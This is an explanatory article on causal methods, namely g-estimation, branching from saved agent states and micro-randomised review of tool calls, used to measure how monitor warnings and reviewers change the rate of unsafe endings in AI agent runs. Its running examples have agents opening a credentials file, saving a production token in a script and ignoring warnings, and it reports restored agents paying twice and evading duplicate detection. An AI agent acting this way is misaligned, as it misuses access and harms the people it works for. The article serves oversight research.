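The protection disappears if the probabilities are wrong. An analyst who assumes the monitor always warned with probability 0.5, and makes no outcome prediction, gets the misleading +11.6 again. But with the correct $q$, the answer is still −0.10. Vansteelandt and Joffe describe this double robustness, which means that if the blip model is right, only one of the other two models, of the overseer or of the outcome, also has to be right.

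Fitting $q$ is difficult in practice because it predicts an adjusted outcome, and the adjustment depends on the blips the analyst is still estimating. Lewis and Syrgkanis avoid this by predicting the recorded outcome and the later interventions separately, each from the history at $t$. They fit the predictions on one part of the data and calculate the prediction errors on another, then swap the parts. The method is not fully doubly robust, but small errors in the predictions have only a second-order effect on the blip estimates. The analyst can therefore use flexible machine learning for the predictions and still get valid confidence intervals for the coefficients.

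### Effects that vary with the history

To let the second warning's effect depend on the file, we would write $b_2(h) = \psi_{20} + \psi_{21}L$ and solve two equations instead of one. In the constructed data this gives $\psi_{20} = -0.10$ and $\psi_{21} = 0$, so the effect is the same whatever the value of $L$. For real agents, we might let the effect depend on the type of command, the number of earlier errors and whether the agent has already ignored a warning. Sawarni and colleagues, who use these estimators on randomised interventions, also fit different coefficients for different stages of a task.

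The blip model has to include only the features that change the intervention's effect. The model of the overseer has to include every feature that both prompted the intervention and predicts the outcome, which may be a much longer list. *DeepBlip* (2025), a neural network method, is designed for effects that depend on the history in complicated ways. It fits the blips and then accumulates them to predict outcomes under a sequence of treatments.

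Suppose an analyst fits a constant effect when the true effect varies. At the last decision point, the estimate settles on a weighted average of the true blips,

$$\frac{E[\,e(H)\{1-e(H)\}\,b(H)\,]}{E[\,e(H)\{1-e(H)\}\,]}.$$

The weights are largest where the probability of intervening is closest to 50%, which can distort estimates for safety monitors. Suppose that a warning lowers the risk by 15 percentage points after the agent opens the file and by 5 points otherwise, with half of the runs in each group. If the monitor warns 99% of the time after the agent opens the file and 50% of the time otherwise, the weights are 0.0099 and 0.25. The estimate is then about −5.4 points, although the average effect across all runs is −10, because almost all of the weight falls on the less dangerous runs, where the warning has less effect. If the probability of intervening is the same everywhere, as in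 the experiments of Sawarni and colleagues, the weights are equal and do not distort the estimate.

A wrong blip model also biases the estimates for earlier decision points. Suppose the constructed example keeps its original probabilities, but the second warning's effect is −15 points if the agent has opened the file and −5 if it hasn't, instead of −10 in both groups. The constant model still gives −10. Adjusting the outcomes with that estimate gives a first blip of −3 points, but the true value is still −4. The two estimates happen to add up to the correct total of −13, but the team would undervalue the first warning and wouldn't learn that the second is three times as effective once the agent has opened the file.

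Lewis and Syrgkanis show how such errors can build up over a long run. Their error bound depends on how strongly each intervention is associated with later ones, relative to the randomness in the overseer's choices. The bound grows polynomially with the number of decision points if the association is weak and exponentially if it is strong. In the constructed data, the first warning lowers the chance of a second by only 12 percentage points, so an error of 5 points in the second blip shifts the first by 0.6 points. Errors in later blips would shift earlier ones much more in a system where one blocked command often leads to several more.

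When the outcome is yes-or-no and unsafe actions are rare, a constant effect in percentage points is almost certainly wrong, because a blip of −10 points is impossible after a history with a 3% risk. Analysts often model yes-or-no outcomes on the log-odds scale to keep the predicted risks between 0 and 1. But we can't remove an effect on the log-odds from the outcome of an individual run, as we did by adding 0.10, so the method no longer protects against a wrong outcome model. For rare events, modeling the effect as a ratio is easier. If a warning halves the risk, the analyst removes its effect by doubling the outcome of each run that received it.

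### From blips to the value of a rule

Adding −0.04 and −0.10 gave the right total because the second warning's effect was the same after every history. In general, the sum has to allow for the effect of early interventions on later histories. Lewis and Syrgkanis restate a theorem by Robins that does so using only the histories in the log:

$$E[Y(\pi)] = E\Bigl[\,Y + \sum_{t} \{\pi(H_t) - A_t\}\, b_t(H_t;\pi)\Bigr].$$

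Each term adjusts the outcome for one decision. We add the blip if the rule would have intervened and the overseer didn't, subtract it if the overseer intervened and the rule would not have, and make no adjustment if they agree.

This works because we can replace the overseer with the rule one decision at a time, starting from the last. When we replace the decision at $t$, the rule already applies to all later decisions, while the overseer still makes all earlier ones. The histories at $t$ are therefore the ones in the log, and the average change in the outcome is the blip with continuation $\pi$. Once we have replaced every decision, the changes add up to the difference between the logged average and the value of the rule.

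We can test this on the rule that always gives the first warning and repeats it only if the agent opens the file. The logged average is 35%. Half of the runs lacked the first warning, and its blip under this continuation is −2 points, so the first correction is −1 point. At the second decision point, we add a blip of −10 points for the 1,000 runs in which the agent opened the file but got no warning, and subtract it for the 1,000 in which the agent left the file alone but got a warning. These two corrections cancel, so the result is 34%, the same as with the g-formula. Using the first warning's −4-point blip from the "never warns" continuation would have wrongly given 33%. An analyst who wants to compare several rules therefore generally has to fit a separate set of blips for each.

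The same sum measures how much the existing monitor has reduced the unsafe share. Each warning was given in half of the runs, so removing both effects raises the unsafe share by $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$ points, from 35% to 42%. *Difference-in-Differences for Heterogeneous Effects of General Treatment Strategies Accounting for Time-Varying Covariates* (2026) points out that blips can be used this way to measure the total effect of past interventions.

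### Compared with the g-formula and weighting

| Method | What the analyst has to model | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| G-formula | How the agent behaves after each choice, and how runs end | Errors in the simulated behaviour accumulate, and a useless warning can appear to work |
| Inverse probability weighting | How likely the overseer was to intervene | A few runs dominate when some choices were almost certain |
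| G-estimation | How each intervention's effect depends on the history, plus either the overseer's choices or the expected outcome | The effect varies in ways the model leaves out, and the error carries over to earlier blips |

G-estimation avoids the null paradox that affects the simulated g-formula. If warnings have no effect, every blip is zero, and any blip model can represent that by setting its coefficients to zero. The blip model is then correct, and as long as the analyst also has the overseer's warning probabilities right, a useless warning won't look effective just because the log is large.

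G-estimation is also more stable than weighting when a choice is nearly certain. If a monitor warns 99% of the time after some history, weighting counts each rare run without the warning 100 times, whereas the multiplier $A_t - e(H_t)$ stays between -1 and 1. In *Living forwards or understanding backwards?*, Liang, Türkmen and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods for measuring how consistently taking statins affects cholesterol. They warn that strong feedback between treatment and health makes treatment predictable from the patient's history, which can produce extreme weights.

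This stability can be misleading, though. If the monitor always warns after some history, $A_t - e(H_t)$ is zero there and those runs contribute nothing to that decision point's equation. The fitted model will still give a blip for that history by extrapolating from other histories, but we cannot check that extrapolation against the data. With weighting, the same gap shows up as a group with no comparison runs.

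Modelling effects can greatly reduce the standard error in long runs. Suppose the earlier monitor, which warns with probability one half at each of ten decision points, has 10,000 runs and about half end unsafely. Comparing the ten or so runs with every warning to the ten or so with none gives a standard error of about 22 points. If each warning's effect is the same after every history, we can estimate ten blips from all 10,000 runs, and their sum has a standard error of about 3 points. A marginal structural model with one term per warning would do equally well here. Liang and colleagues prove that its coefficients equal the blips when effects are linear and don't vary with the history, which is why both methods gave −0.04 and −0.10 in the constructed data. The marginal model is simpler to fit, so g-estimation is most worthwhile when the overseer needs to know after which histories a warning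 helps.

UC Davis notes that researchers often apply two or three of these methods to the same data and treat agreement as informal evidence that none of the models is badly wrong. This is a sensible check on the models, but all three methods assume sequential exchangeability, so they could agree on a wrong answer if that assumption fails. Liang and colleagues describe a version of g-estimation that relaxes the assumption by using an instrumental variable, which changes whether treatment happens but has no other effect on the outcome. For agents, random outages of the warning service might qualify if they don't also affect the agent's tools.

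## The case for branching from the same state

All three g-methods estimate what would have happened if the overseer had chosen differently. Medicine has to rely on such estimates because nobody can return a patient to last month and withhold the drug. With a software agent, an experimenter can often restore the files, the conversation and the running programs to the moment before a warning. The experimenter can then branch from that state by running the agent without the warning, and observe an outcome that an ordinary log can't contain.

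The experimenter runs the agent from the same state with and without the intervention, so the overseer's reasons for intervening no longer affect the comparison. If an agent in the constructed example has misread the task, it carries the misreading into both branches. The experimenter can also study histories after which the monitor always warned, even though logs contain no unwarned runs for comparison.

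### From a saved state to an effect

1. Restore the run to the decision point, either by loading a snapshot or by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning.
2. Check that the restored run matches the original up to that point.
3. Apply the intervention in one branch and withhold it in the other.
4. Let the same agent continue many times from each branch, with the chosen continuation in force.
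5. Compare how often the two sets of continuations end unsafely.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a system that uses logs to carry out the first two steps for teams of agents. It restarts the agents, answers each model or tool call with the recorded result, and stops if a call doesn't match the record. This check matters because the perturbation is the only difference between the branches when their prefixes are identical (*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, 2026).

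With $K$ continuations per branch, the estimated blip at history $h$ is

$$\hat b(h;\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_1^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_0^{(k)},$$

where $Y_1^{(k)}$ is the outcome of the $k$th continuation with the intervention and $Y_0^{(k)}$ the outcome of the $k$th without it. Each average is a simulation of the g-formula from decision point $t$ onwards:

$$E[Y_t(a;\pi) \mid H_t = h] = \sum E[Y \mid h_T, \pi(h_T)]\; P(l_{t+1} \mid h, a) \prod_{j=t+2}^{T} P(l_j \mid h_{j-1}, \pi(h_{j-1})).$$

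The sum covers everything that could happen after $t$. A branching experiment replaces the fitted models with the real agent and its real tools, which draw each $l_j$ from the right distribution. Because there are no fitted models to get wrong, the null paradox can't arise.

The experimenter can also change the continuation easily by running a different rule after the branch. In the constructed example, branching at the first decision point would give both the −2.8 points under the logged monitor and the −4.0 points with no later warnings, without requiring a model of the second warning's effect.

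Detecting a 10-percentage-point effect at a single state takes nearly 400 continuations per branch if about half of them end unsafely. To estimate an average effect, it is more efficient to spread the same number over many states. One continuation per branch may even be enough for some purposes. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) repeated their branches five times in *Calibration Is Not Control*, the best action changed at only 4.2% of states in one environment and 8.3% in another.

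### The recorded ending is the wrong comparison

Restoring failed runs, adding a warning and counting how many now succeed can overstate the warning's effect. In the constructed data, the agent opened the credentials file and received no warning in 600 runs, and 340 of those ended unsafely. If we restore those 340 to the second decision point, with any misreading intact, and give the second warning, about 160 (47%) will end safely. But if we restore them and give no warning, about 126 will end safely anyway, because the first ending was partly bad luck. The warning accounts for the other 34 runs, so its true effect is 10 percentage points.

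A restart placebo removes this error. The experimenter restores the run, changes nothing and lets the agent continue. When the intervention is a warning, the unwarned branch is the placebo, provided that the experimenter runs it rather than using the recorded ending.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, met a related problem while trying to find which step caused an agent to fail. The method restores a run to a step, changes something there, and lets the agent redo everything afterwards. It has five operations:

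- redraw the agent's action from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
- edit the history
- switch to another model from that step on

A warning is an edit to the history, while a tool restriction replaces the tool's result with a refusal.

Shah mainly uses the first operation and compares the new outcomes with the recorded one. Redrawing an early, irrelevant step also redraws the decisive step later, so the irrelevant step seems to have an effect. Shah addresses this with the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, reasoning that after this step a new decision no longer rescues the run.

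The evidence for the method is thin. Shah tested it on two small synthetic models with known answers. In one, the rule correctly identified the middle of three steps as decisive. In the other, the failure occurred only when two steps both went wrong. A second estimator, which averages each step's contribution over different combinations of the others, gave those two steps nearly equal credit (0.44 and 0.45). The demonstrations used mocked tools, and Shah doesn't report an accuracy figure for real agent failures.

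Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructed a case that shows how serious the confound is. In a four-step chain, steps 1 and 3 have no influence on anything. Step 2 retrieves one of two documents at random, and step 4 acts on that document 90% of the time. The score weights the retrieval and the action equally. Both were 1 in the recorded run, so the score was 1. We add a last column comparing each redraw with a restart placebo, which keeps the recorded action at that step and redraws only the later steps.

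| Step | Role | Redraw compared with recorded score | Redraw compared with restart placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 3 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the recorded score is the baseline, the useless first step looks exactly as important as the retrieval, and Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain. Using the placebo as the baseline distinguishes the two steps. Shah's rule picked the final action in all 60 of Mahale's simulated runs. That choice is defensible as an answer to where the outcome became fixed, but not to which step made the difference.

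Mahale's solution is to reuse the recorded run's random draws after the change, a technique known as common random numbers. Useless steps then always score exactly zero. But the retrieval also scores zero in about one run in ten, when its direct influence and its influence through the final action cancel. A zero from one replay with the same random draws is therefore weak evidence that an intervention does nothing. Mahale tested this on synthetic structures, not on a language model.

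### ReplayRCA: replacing one action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, made the restart placebo part of the score. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and stock corrections in a simulated shop. After an agent fails a task, a second model reads the whole run, picks a step $t$ and proposes one replacement action $a'$. The software repeats the recorded actions up to that step, checks that every tool result is identical to the original byte for byte, and makes the replacement. The original agent then finishes alone. The score is

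$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's own action and $Y = 1$ now means success. The second model can't send the agent advice, because the software discards or shortens any free text in the replacement.

The test set consists of 62 failures from which the agents rarely recovered. In screening, Canale and Soulis restarted each run five times from its first irreversible action, without changing anything, and kept it only if at most one restart succeeded. The average success rate from that point was 3.5%. But when they later restarted the same runs from randomly chosen steps, again without changes, 27.7% succeeded. The chance of recovery depends heavily on the step, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the intervention.

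In one failed run, nine models chose to correct an email at step 43, where the placebo succeeded one time in five. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded. The agent's own action at step 42 led to success three times in five, so the refund change scored −60 points. Without this placebo, the change would have looked like a harmless failure to help.

Across the 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest model scored +32.3. A single well-placed action can therefore save many runs that would otherwise fail, although there were five failures that no model repaired. The ranking of the models isn't reliable, because none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

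In a second test, closer to real oversight, a supervising model watched each run without knowing how it would end and could replace one action just before that action became irreversible. The test mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs in which the agent almost always succeeded, and each intervention carried a 5-point penalty.

| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs (points) | Interventions in succeeding runs | Net score |
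|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards, 14.5 points more than when it intervened live (interval 5 to 23). When live, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. A model that explains failures well may therefore be a poor supervisor, though only one of the four models tested in both roles showed a clear gap.

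The net scores depend on the test set, in which 71% of runs were heading for failure. If only 5% had been, we calculate that Gemini 3.8 Flash's net score would fall from 29.1 to about 2.4, even with the same effects and intervention rates. The agent also almost never recovered from these failures by itself, so intervening in those runs could do little harm.

### Refreshing what the agent sees

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses branching to study when a simpler intervention, called a refresh, helps an agent that is acting on outdated or missing information. In a refresh, the harness checks the environment again and adds the current observation to the context.

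The study's agent, Qwen3-14B, worked on household tasks in ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through each task, the harness left the agent's observation alone, replaced it with an older one, or removed its content, without changing the household itself. The run then branched after 0, 1, 2 or 4 further actions, with a refresh in one branch and none in the other. The model always chose its most likely next word, so each branch needed only one continuation, and the researchers could see which runs the refresh rescued and which it harmed.

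In the main set of 106 tasks, the results were:

| Observation | Rescues | Harms | Change in success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points (−9.4 to 0.9) |
| Two steps old | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points (−2.8 to 16.0) |

The refresh did 10.4 points better when the observation was old than when it was correct (interval 0 to 20.8). In a second set of 100 tasks, the difference was only 4 points (−5 to 14). The evidence that a refresh helps more after a fault is clearer among the 93 main tasks that the agent completed without intervention. In these tasks, an immediate refresh lowered success by 6.5 points when the observation was correct and raised it by 7.5 points when it was old. But restricting the comparison to these tasks makes refreshing a correct observation look worse, because a refresh can't rescue a run that was already going to succeed.

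Delay made little visible difference. Among the 93 tasks, the gap between old and correct observations was 14.0 points after 0 actions, 18.3 after 1, 15.1 after 2 and 14.0 after 4. The interval for the 0-action gap runs from 2 to 25 points, so the experiment can't establish that timing matters.

Surprisingly, a refresh that checked the environment but hid the answer from the agent still raised success by 10.5 points, compared with 13.4 for the full refresh. Both refreshes came four actions after an old observation, in a separate set of 67 tasks. The hidden refresh also rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued. Asking the agent to plan again without checking anything raised success by 1.5 points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent with an extra action rather than from the correct information.

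A restart placebo would not show this distinction because it adds nothing to the context. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on security tasks, instead uses a control message with the same structure as the real intervention but no useful guidance. To test whether a warning's content matters, an experimenter needs both this placebo message and an unchanged branch.

Xiao and colleagues then used the branched outcomes from the 93 tasks to train a selective rule. It predicts the chance that the observation is faulty and the chances of success with and without a refresh. It refreshes at most once, when a fault looks likely and the predicted benefit outweighs the predicted harm, with harm counted double. They tested it on 75 new tasks, each under four conditions:

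| Observation | Success without refresh | Success with the rule | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.33% | 81.33% | 0 | 0 |
| One step old | 68.00% | 69.33% | 1 | 0 |
| Two steps old | 60.00% | 69.33% | 9 | 2 |
| Missing | 72.00% | 73.33% | 1 | 0 |
| All 300 runs | 70.33% | 73.33% | 11 | 2 |

The overall gain was 3 points (interval 0.7 to 5.7). A simpler rule that refreshed about as often, but checked only for faulty observations, gained 2 points. The difference between the two rules could be due to chance (interval −0.7 to 2.7).

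The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Three quarters of the test runs had a planted fault, and the rule never acted in the others. The test also made timing easier, since the rule could trigger a refresh only one, two or four actions after the point where a fault could occur. A deployed rule would have to check throughout the run, which would give it more chances to interrupt an agent that was doing well.

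### Editing the transcript or changing the world

Suppose the agent in the login example has found the production token and saved it in a script. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of blocking the search could restore this later state and delete the search from the transcript. The transcript would no longer show that the agent had found the token, but the script would still contain it. If the researcher instead restored the run to just before the search and blocked it there, neither the transcript nor the script would contain the token.

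Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish the two effects that these experiments measure. Write $Y(a,s)$ for the outcome when the transcript shows intervention $a$ and the world is in state $s$, and $S(a)$ for the state that the intervention would have led to. Editing only the transcript gives a controlled direct effect,

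$$E[Y(1,s) - Y(0,s)],$$

while changing the world too gives the total effect,

$$E[Y(1,S(1)) - Y(0,S(0))].$$

In the constructed example, the first warning works only by keeping agents away from the credentials file. By the second decision point, each agent has already opened the file or left it alone, so restoring runs to that point and adding the first warning to the transcript gives a direct effect of zero. Branching before the first warning gives the total effect of −4 points. An overseer deciding whether to warn needs the total effect. The direct effect is useful for checking whether an old message in the context is still influencing the agent.

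Editing the transcript can also create combinations of transcript and environment that would never occur. An agent that sees no record of a search but finds the token in its own script may behave unlike any agent in ordinary use. To measure a total effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend either branching before the event or changing the transcript and the environment together.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a direct effect of this kind in conversations where users revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as recorded, and had the model write its final answer again. Among 1,924 conversations with a right or wrong outcome, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

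The original user was a simulator that chose what to reveal next in response to the assistant. If the assistant had said only "Acknowledged", some of the user's messages would have been different. The results therefore leave out any effect that the assistant's replies had through the user, as Li and colleagues note. When a warning makes an agent ask the developer a question, most of the warning's effect comes from the developer's answer, so replaying the developer's old messages would miss it.

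Answers that change by chance also affect these counts, because each new answer is compared with the recorded one. In a follow-up with one model, Li and colleagues replaced single replies and compared the results with unedited replays. Of 219 edits, 57 improved the outcome, 35 worsened it and 127 left it unchanged. The average gain was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 (interval 0.027 to 0.154), so the edits helped more than rerunning the model without them.

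### Whether the restored run is the same run

Copies restored from a snapshot can agree with one another even when the snapshot is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each one five times, using a scripted policy in place of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the random number generator's position, so every copy started from the same wrong point in the random sequence. Either saving that position or rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded steps removed all the differences.

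How much this matters depends on the claim. If both branches start from the same restored copy, the comparison is still fair. The original sequence of tool failures is needed for a claim about what would have happened in one particular run, but not for an average over fresh randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers measure and report how often restored runs agree with the original runs. In their test the final grade was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have found nothing wrong.

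Missing information about the agent does more harm than a misplaced random number. Suppose the agents in the constructed example misread the task in private reasoning that the snapshot leaves out. Of the original agents that opened the file without a first warning, 67% have misread the task. If the restored agents interpret the task afresh, only 50% will misread it. The estimated effect of the second warning is still −10 points, because in this example the warning works equally well whether or not the agent has misread the task. If the warning instead lowered the risk by 20 points for agents that understood the task and had no effect on the rest, its true effect at these states would be −6.7 points, but the branches would still give an estimate of −10.

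Language models on shared servers rarely reproduce their outputs exactly. Mahale cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different versions. The varying load on the server caused the differences by slightly changing the model's arithmetic. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not reproduce any of four responses from a hosted model, but reproduced all 34 on a system they controlled.

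Luan and colleagues measured how often rerunning a failed run reproduced the same failure. Starting again from the beginning reproduced it 68% of the time, and SymTrace's replay raised this to 81%. In about one in five replays, then, the original failure did not recur even though nobody had tried to fix it. Rewinding makes the two branches more alike, but experimenters still need repeated continuations and an unchanged branch.

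### What nobody can rewind

Restoring the agent's computer does not undo changes the agent made elsewhere, such as paying a customer, emailing a supplier or using up a one-time code. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found failures in the rollback functions of five agent frameworks, including restored agents that relied on outside information that had since changed. A restored agent can also cause damage by repeating an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that an agent tends to word its request slightly differently after a restore, so a payment service may treat the request as new and pay twice. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that these differences let repeated calls evade duplicate detection.

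Experimenters can avoid this by using a stand-in for the outside service, as Shah does. Recorded responses work only until the branches diverge, because the log contains no response to a request that the original agent never made. After that, the stand-in has to generate replies, so the estimate again relies on a fitted model for one part of the g-formula, and its accuracy depends on how accurate that model is.

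People pose the same difficulty, because a developer who has already seen the agent misuse a token can't answer the agent's question as if nothing had happened. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, note that a recording of a person can't supply responses to situations the person never faced, and that a simulated user who always cooperates can make an agent look too reliable. They recommend checking simulated users against real ones or reporting how much the results change with a different simulation. Branching is therefore most convincing for warnings and restrictions inside a closed environment, and least convincing for clarifying questions, which depend on a person's answer.

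### Cost and the choice of starting points

Running two branches from each of ten decision points in a run, with 20 continuations per branch, requires 400 continuations. Each covers about half a run on average, so together they use roughly as much compute as 200 complete runs, but they all branch from the history of a single run. Most studies therefore branch at a few selected states, and their average results depend on which states they select.

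Suppose again that the second warning lowers the risk by 15 points if the agent has opened the credentials file and by 5 points otherwise. Among runs without a first warning, 60% of agents open the file, so branching from those runs gives an average effect of −11 points. Among runs with a first warning, 40% open it, and the average effect is −9 points. Both estimates are correct for their own starting points, but a company that plans to give every agent the first warning should use the estimate of −9 points, even if all its saved runs come from a period without warnings.

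Reweighting the saved states can correct this only if the old rule sometimes produced the histories that the new one will. If the old monitor gave at most one warning, for example, no saved state contains an agent that has ignored two. The simplest solution is to run the new rule from the start and branch from the states it produces. When that is too expensive, or the environment can't be restored at all, an experimenter can randomise interventions during each run. Sawarni and colleagues chose this design partly because it needs no replay.

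## The case for randomising at each decision point

To randomise within a run, the experimenter specifies in advance which decision points are eligible, such as every proposed tool call. When the agent reaches one, the harness records the history and the proposed action, then randomly decides whether to intervene. The agent continues either way, and the harness randomises again at the next eligible point. This method requires neither a snapshot nor a stand-in for outside services.

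Randomising whether to intervene at each decision point secures the two assumptions that are hardest to defend in ordinary logs. Sequential exchangeability holds because nothing about the run, recorded or unrecorded, can influence the random choice. Overlap holds because either choice can follow any eligible history. Consistency and no interference still need separate arguments, because even with randomisation, one run can change a file that another run reads.

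Suppose the monitor in the constructed example had given each warning with probability one half, whatever the agent did. Of 10,000 runs, about 2,500 would receive both warnings, and 28% of these would end unsafely. About 2,500 would receive neither, and 42% of these would end unsafely. The difference is the true effect of −14 percentage points, whereas the same comparison in the monitor's own log made the warnings look harmful. Comparing runs with and without the second warning gives an effect of −10 points, and the same comparison for the first warning gives −4 points. Both estimates use all 10,000 runs and have a standard error of just under one point.

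With two decision points, randomising at each one is the same experiment as a whole-run trial with four equal arms. In longer runs, a whole-run trial becomes impractical, because ten decision points would require 1,024 arms and nobody knows beforehand how many decision points a run will have. Flipping a coin at each point as it arrives avoids both problems. The design also suits live runs in which a real person answers the agent's clarifying question, where branching is least convincing. Researchers can later use the same runs to study new questions, such as whether warnings work less well after a failed command, provided the harness recorded the relevant features.

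### Phone prompts and step counts

The design comes from mobile health. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials*, wanted to know when a phone app should prompt people to be active. A conventional trial compares people who have the app with people who don't, so it can't show which prompts worked or when. In their trial, HeartSteps, participants wore a step-counting wristband for six weeks. Five times a day, the app randomised whether to send a suggestion, giving 210 decision points per person. It never sent one to somebody driving or already walking, and the researchers recorded those moments as unavailable. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes such trials as aiming to find out whether, and under what circumstances, an app's components are effective.

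These trials can be small. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation on the steps people took soon after a suggestion, even if they were available only half the time. In HeartSteps, each suggestion has its own outcome an hour later. An agent run has only one ending, however many times the harness randomises during it, so researchers can't expect such a small sample to be enough if the outcome is how the run ends.

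*MCMTC*, a framework for choosing between experimental designs, describes micro-randomised trials as a way to study short-term outcomes, such as whether a smoker lapses in the next three hours. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extended the analysis to outcomes measured at the end of a study. The term "excursion" comes from *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) and means a departure from the trial's randomisation. Qian's version compares what would happen if everyone available received a prompt at one decision point with what would happen if nobody did, while randomisation continued as usual before and after that point.

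Qian applied this to 37 HeartSteps participants, using their average daily step count in the sixth week as the outcome. On average, a suggestion in the first five weeks raised that count by an estimated 69 steps (95% interval −107 to 245). The estimated effect of the very first suggestion was 344 steps (−74 to 761), and it changed by −3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). Qian concludes that early suggestions may do more to form habits. That is plausible, but all three intervals include zero, and the trial had only 37 final outcomes despite thousands of randomisations.

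Researchers have also begun to use the design for AI products. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities. Students rated the best activity 1.29 points above the simplest on a seven-point scale (0.29 to 2.29), but they gave ratings for only 91 of 171 sessions. If the activity affected whether students rated it, random assignment doesn't remove the resulting bias.

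### Randomised review of tool calls

In November 2026, Sawarni and colleagues, at Stanford, applied the design to agents themselves. Two of their three experiments concern review. In τ-bench Retail, an agent uses 16 tools to handle orders and accounts for simulated customers. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the harness freezes the proposal, then executes it directly or sends it to a reviewer, with equal probability. Because the proposal is frozen first, the random assignment can't affect that call's type, so reviewed and unreviewed order cancellations, for example, are comparable.

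The reviewer is another language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It receives the store's policy, the conversation and the proposed call, but it can't query the database. It can approve the call, replace it with a different one, or suggest a question for the customer. "Review" is therefore a mixture of doing nothing, overriding the agent and asking for clarification, and its effect depends on how often this reviewer does each.

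Two agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, each attempted 228 Retail tasks ten times, for 2,280 runs per agent. A repeat of the experiment in ToolSandbox, where the same agents operate a simulated phone with 33 tools, added 3,096 runs per agent. Retail runs are scored on whether the task succeeded, while ToolSandbox scores give partial credit.

### Three effects from one set of runs

Sawarni and colleagues report effects for groups of decision points, such as all proposals to cancel an order. Write $g$ for the coin-flip rule and $G$ for a group of histories. The average blip in the group, with continuation $\pi$, is

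$$\tau(G;\pi) = \frac{E_g\bigl[\sum_{t:\,H_t \in G} b(H_t;\pi)\bigr]}{E_g\bigl[\sum_{t:\,H_t \in G} 1\bigr]}.$$

$E_g$ is an average over decision points rather than runs, so a run in which the agent tries to cancel an order five times counts five times. Coin flips determine which calls the reviewer checks in these runs, so the histories are those that agents reach when about half of their calls are checked, even if $\pi$ is a quite different rule.

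The researchers estimate three effects:

| Effect | Comparison | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Blip with randomised continuation, $\tau(G;g)$ | Review this call or don't, then keep flipping coins | Augmented inverse probability weighting |
| Blip with no later intervention, $\tau(G;0)$ | Review this call or don't, then never review again | Structural nested mean model fitted by g-estimation |
| Policy gain, $\Delta(G) = E[Y(\pi_G)] - E[Y(\pi_0)]$ | Review every call in the group throughout the run, or never review anything | A separate structural nested mean model for each rule |

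The blip of a warning, meaning its effect at a single decision point, can differ considerably from the policy gain of warning at every point. Suppose a run has two decision points and the agent heeds only the first warning it gets, so that warning lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and a second adds nothing. If no later warning follows, the blip of a warning at the first decision point is −10 points. If a fair coin decides whether to warn at the second point, the blip is only −5 points, because half of the runs that missed the early warning get a late one that works just as well. The policy gain from warning at both points, compared with never warning, is −10 points.

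If the experimenter gave the second warning at random 20% of the time, the blip with randomised continuation would be −8 points instead of −5. This effect is therefore defined partly by the probability the experimenter chooses. Qian derives the same dependence for health apps in which prompts sent close together weaken each other.

The randomised continuation suits a team that spot-checks a random share of its agents' actions and plans to continue. A team that wants a fixed rule needs the policy gain. The structural models estimate this gain from all the runs, because few runs follow any one rule throughout.

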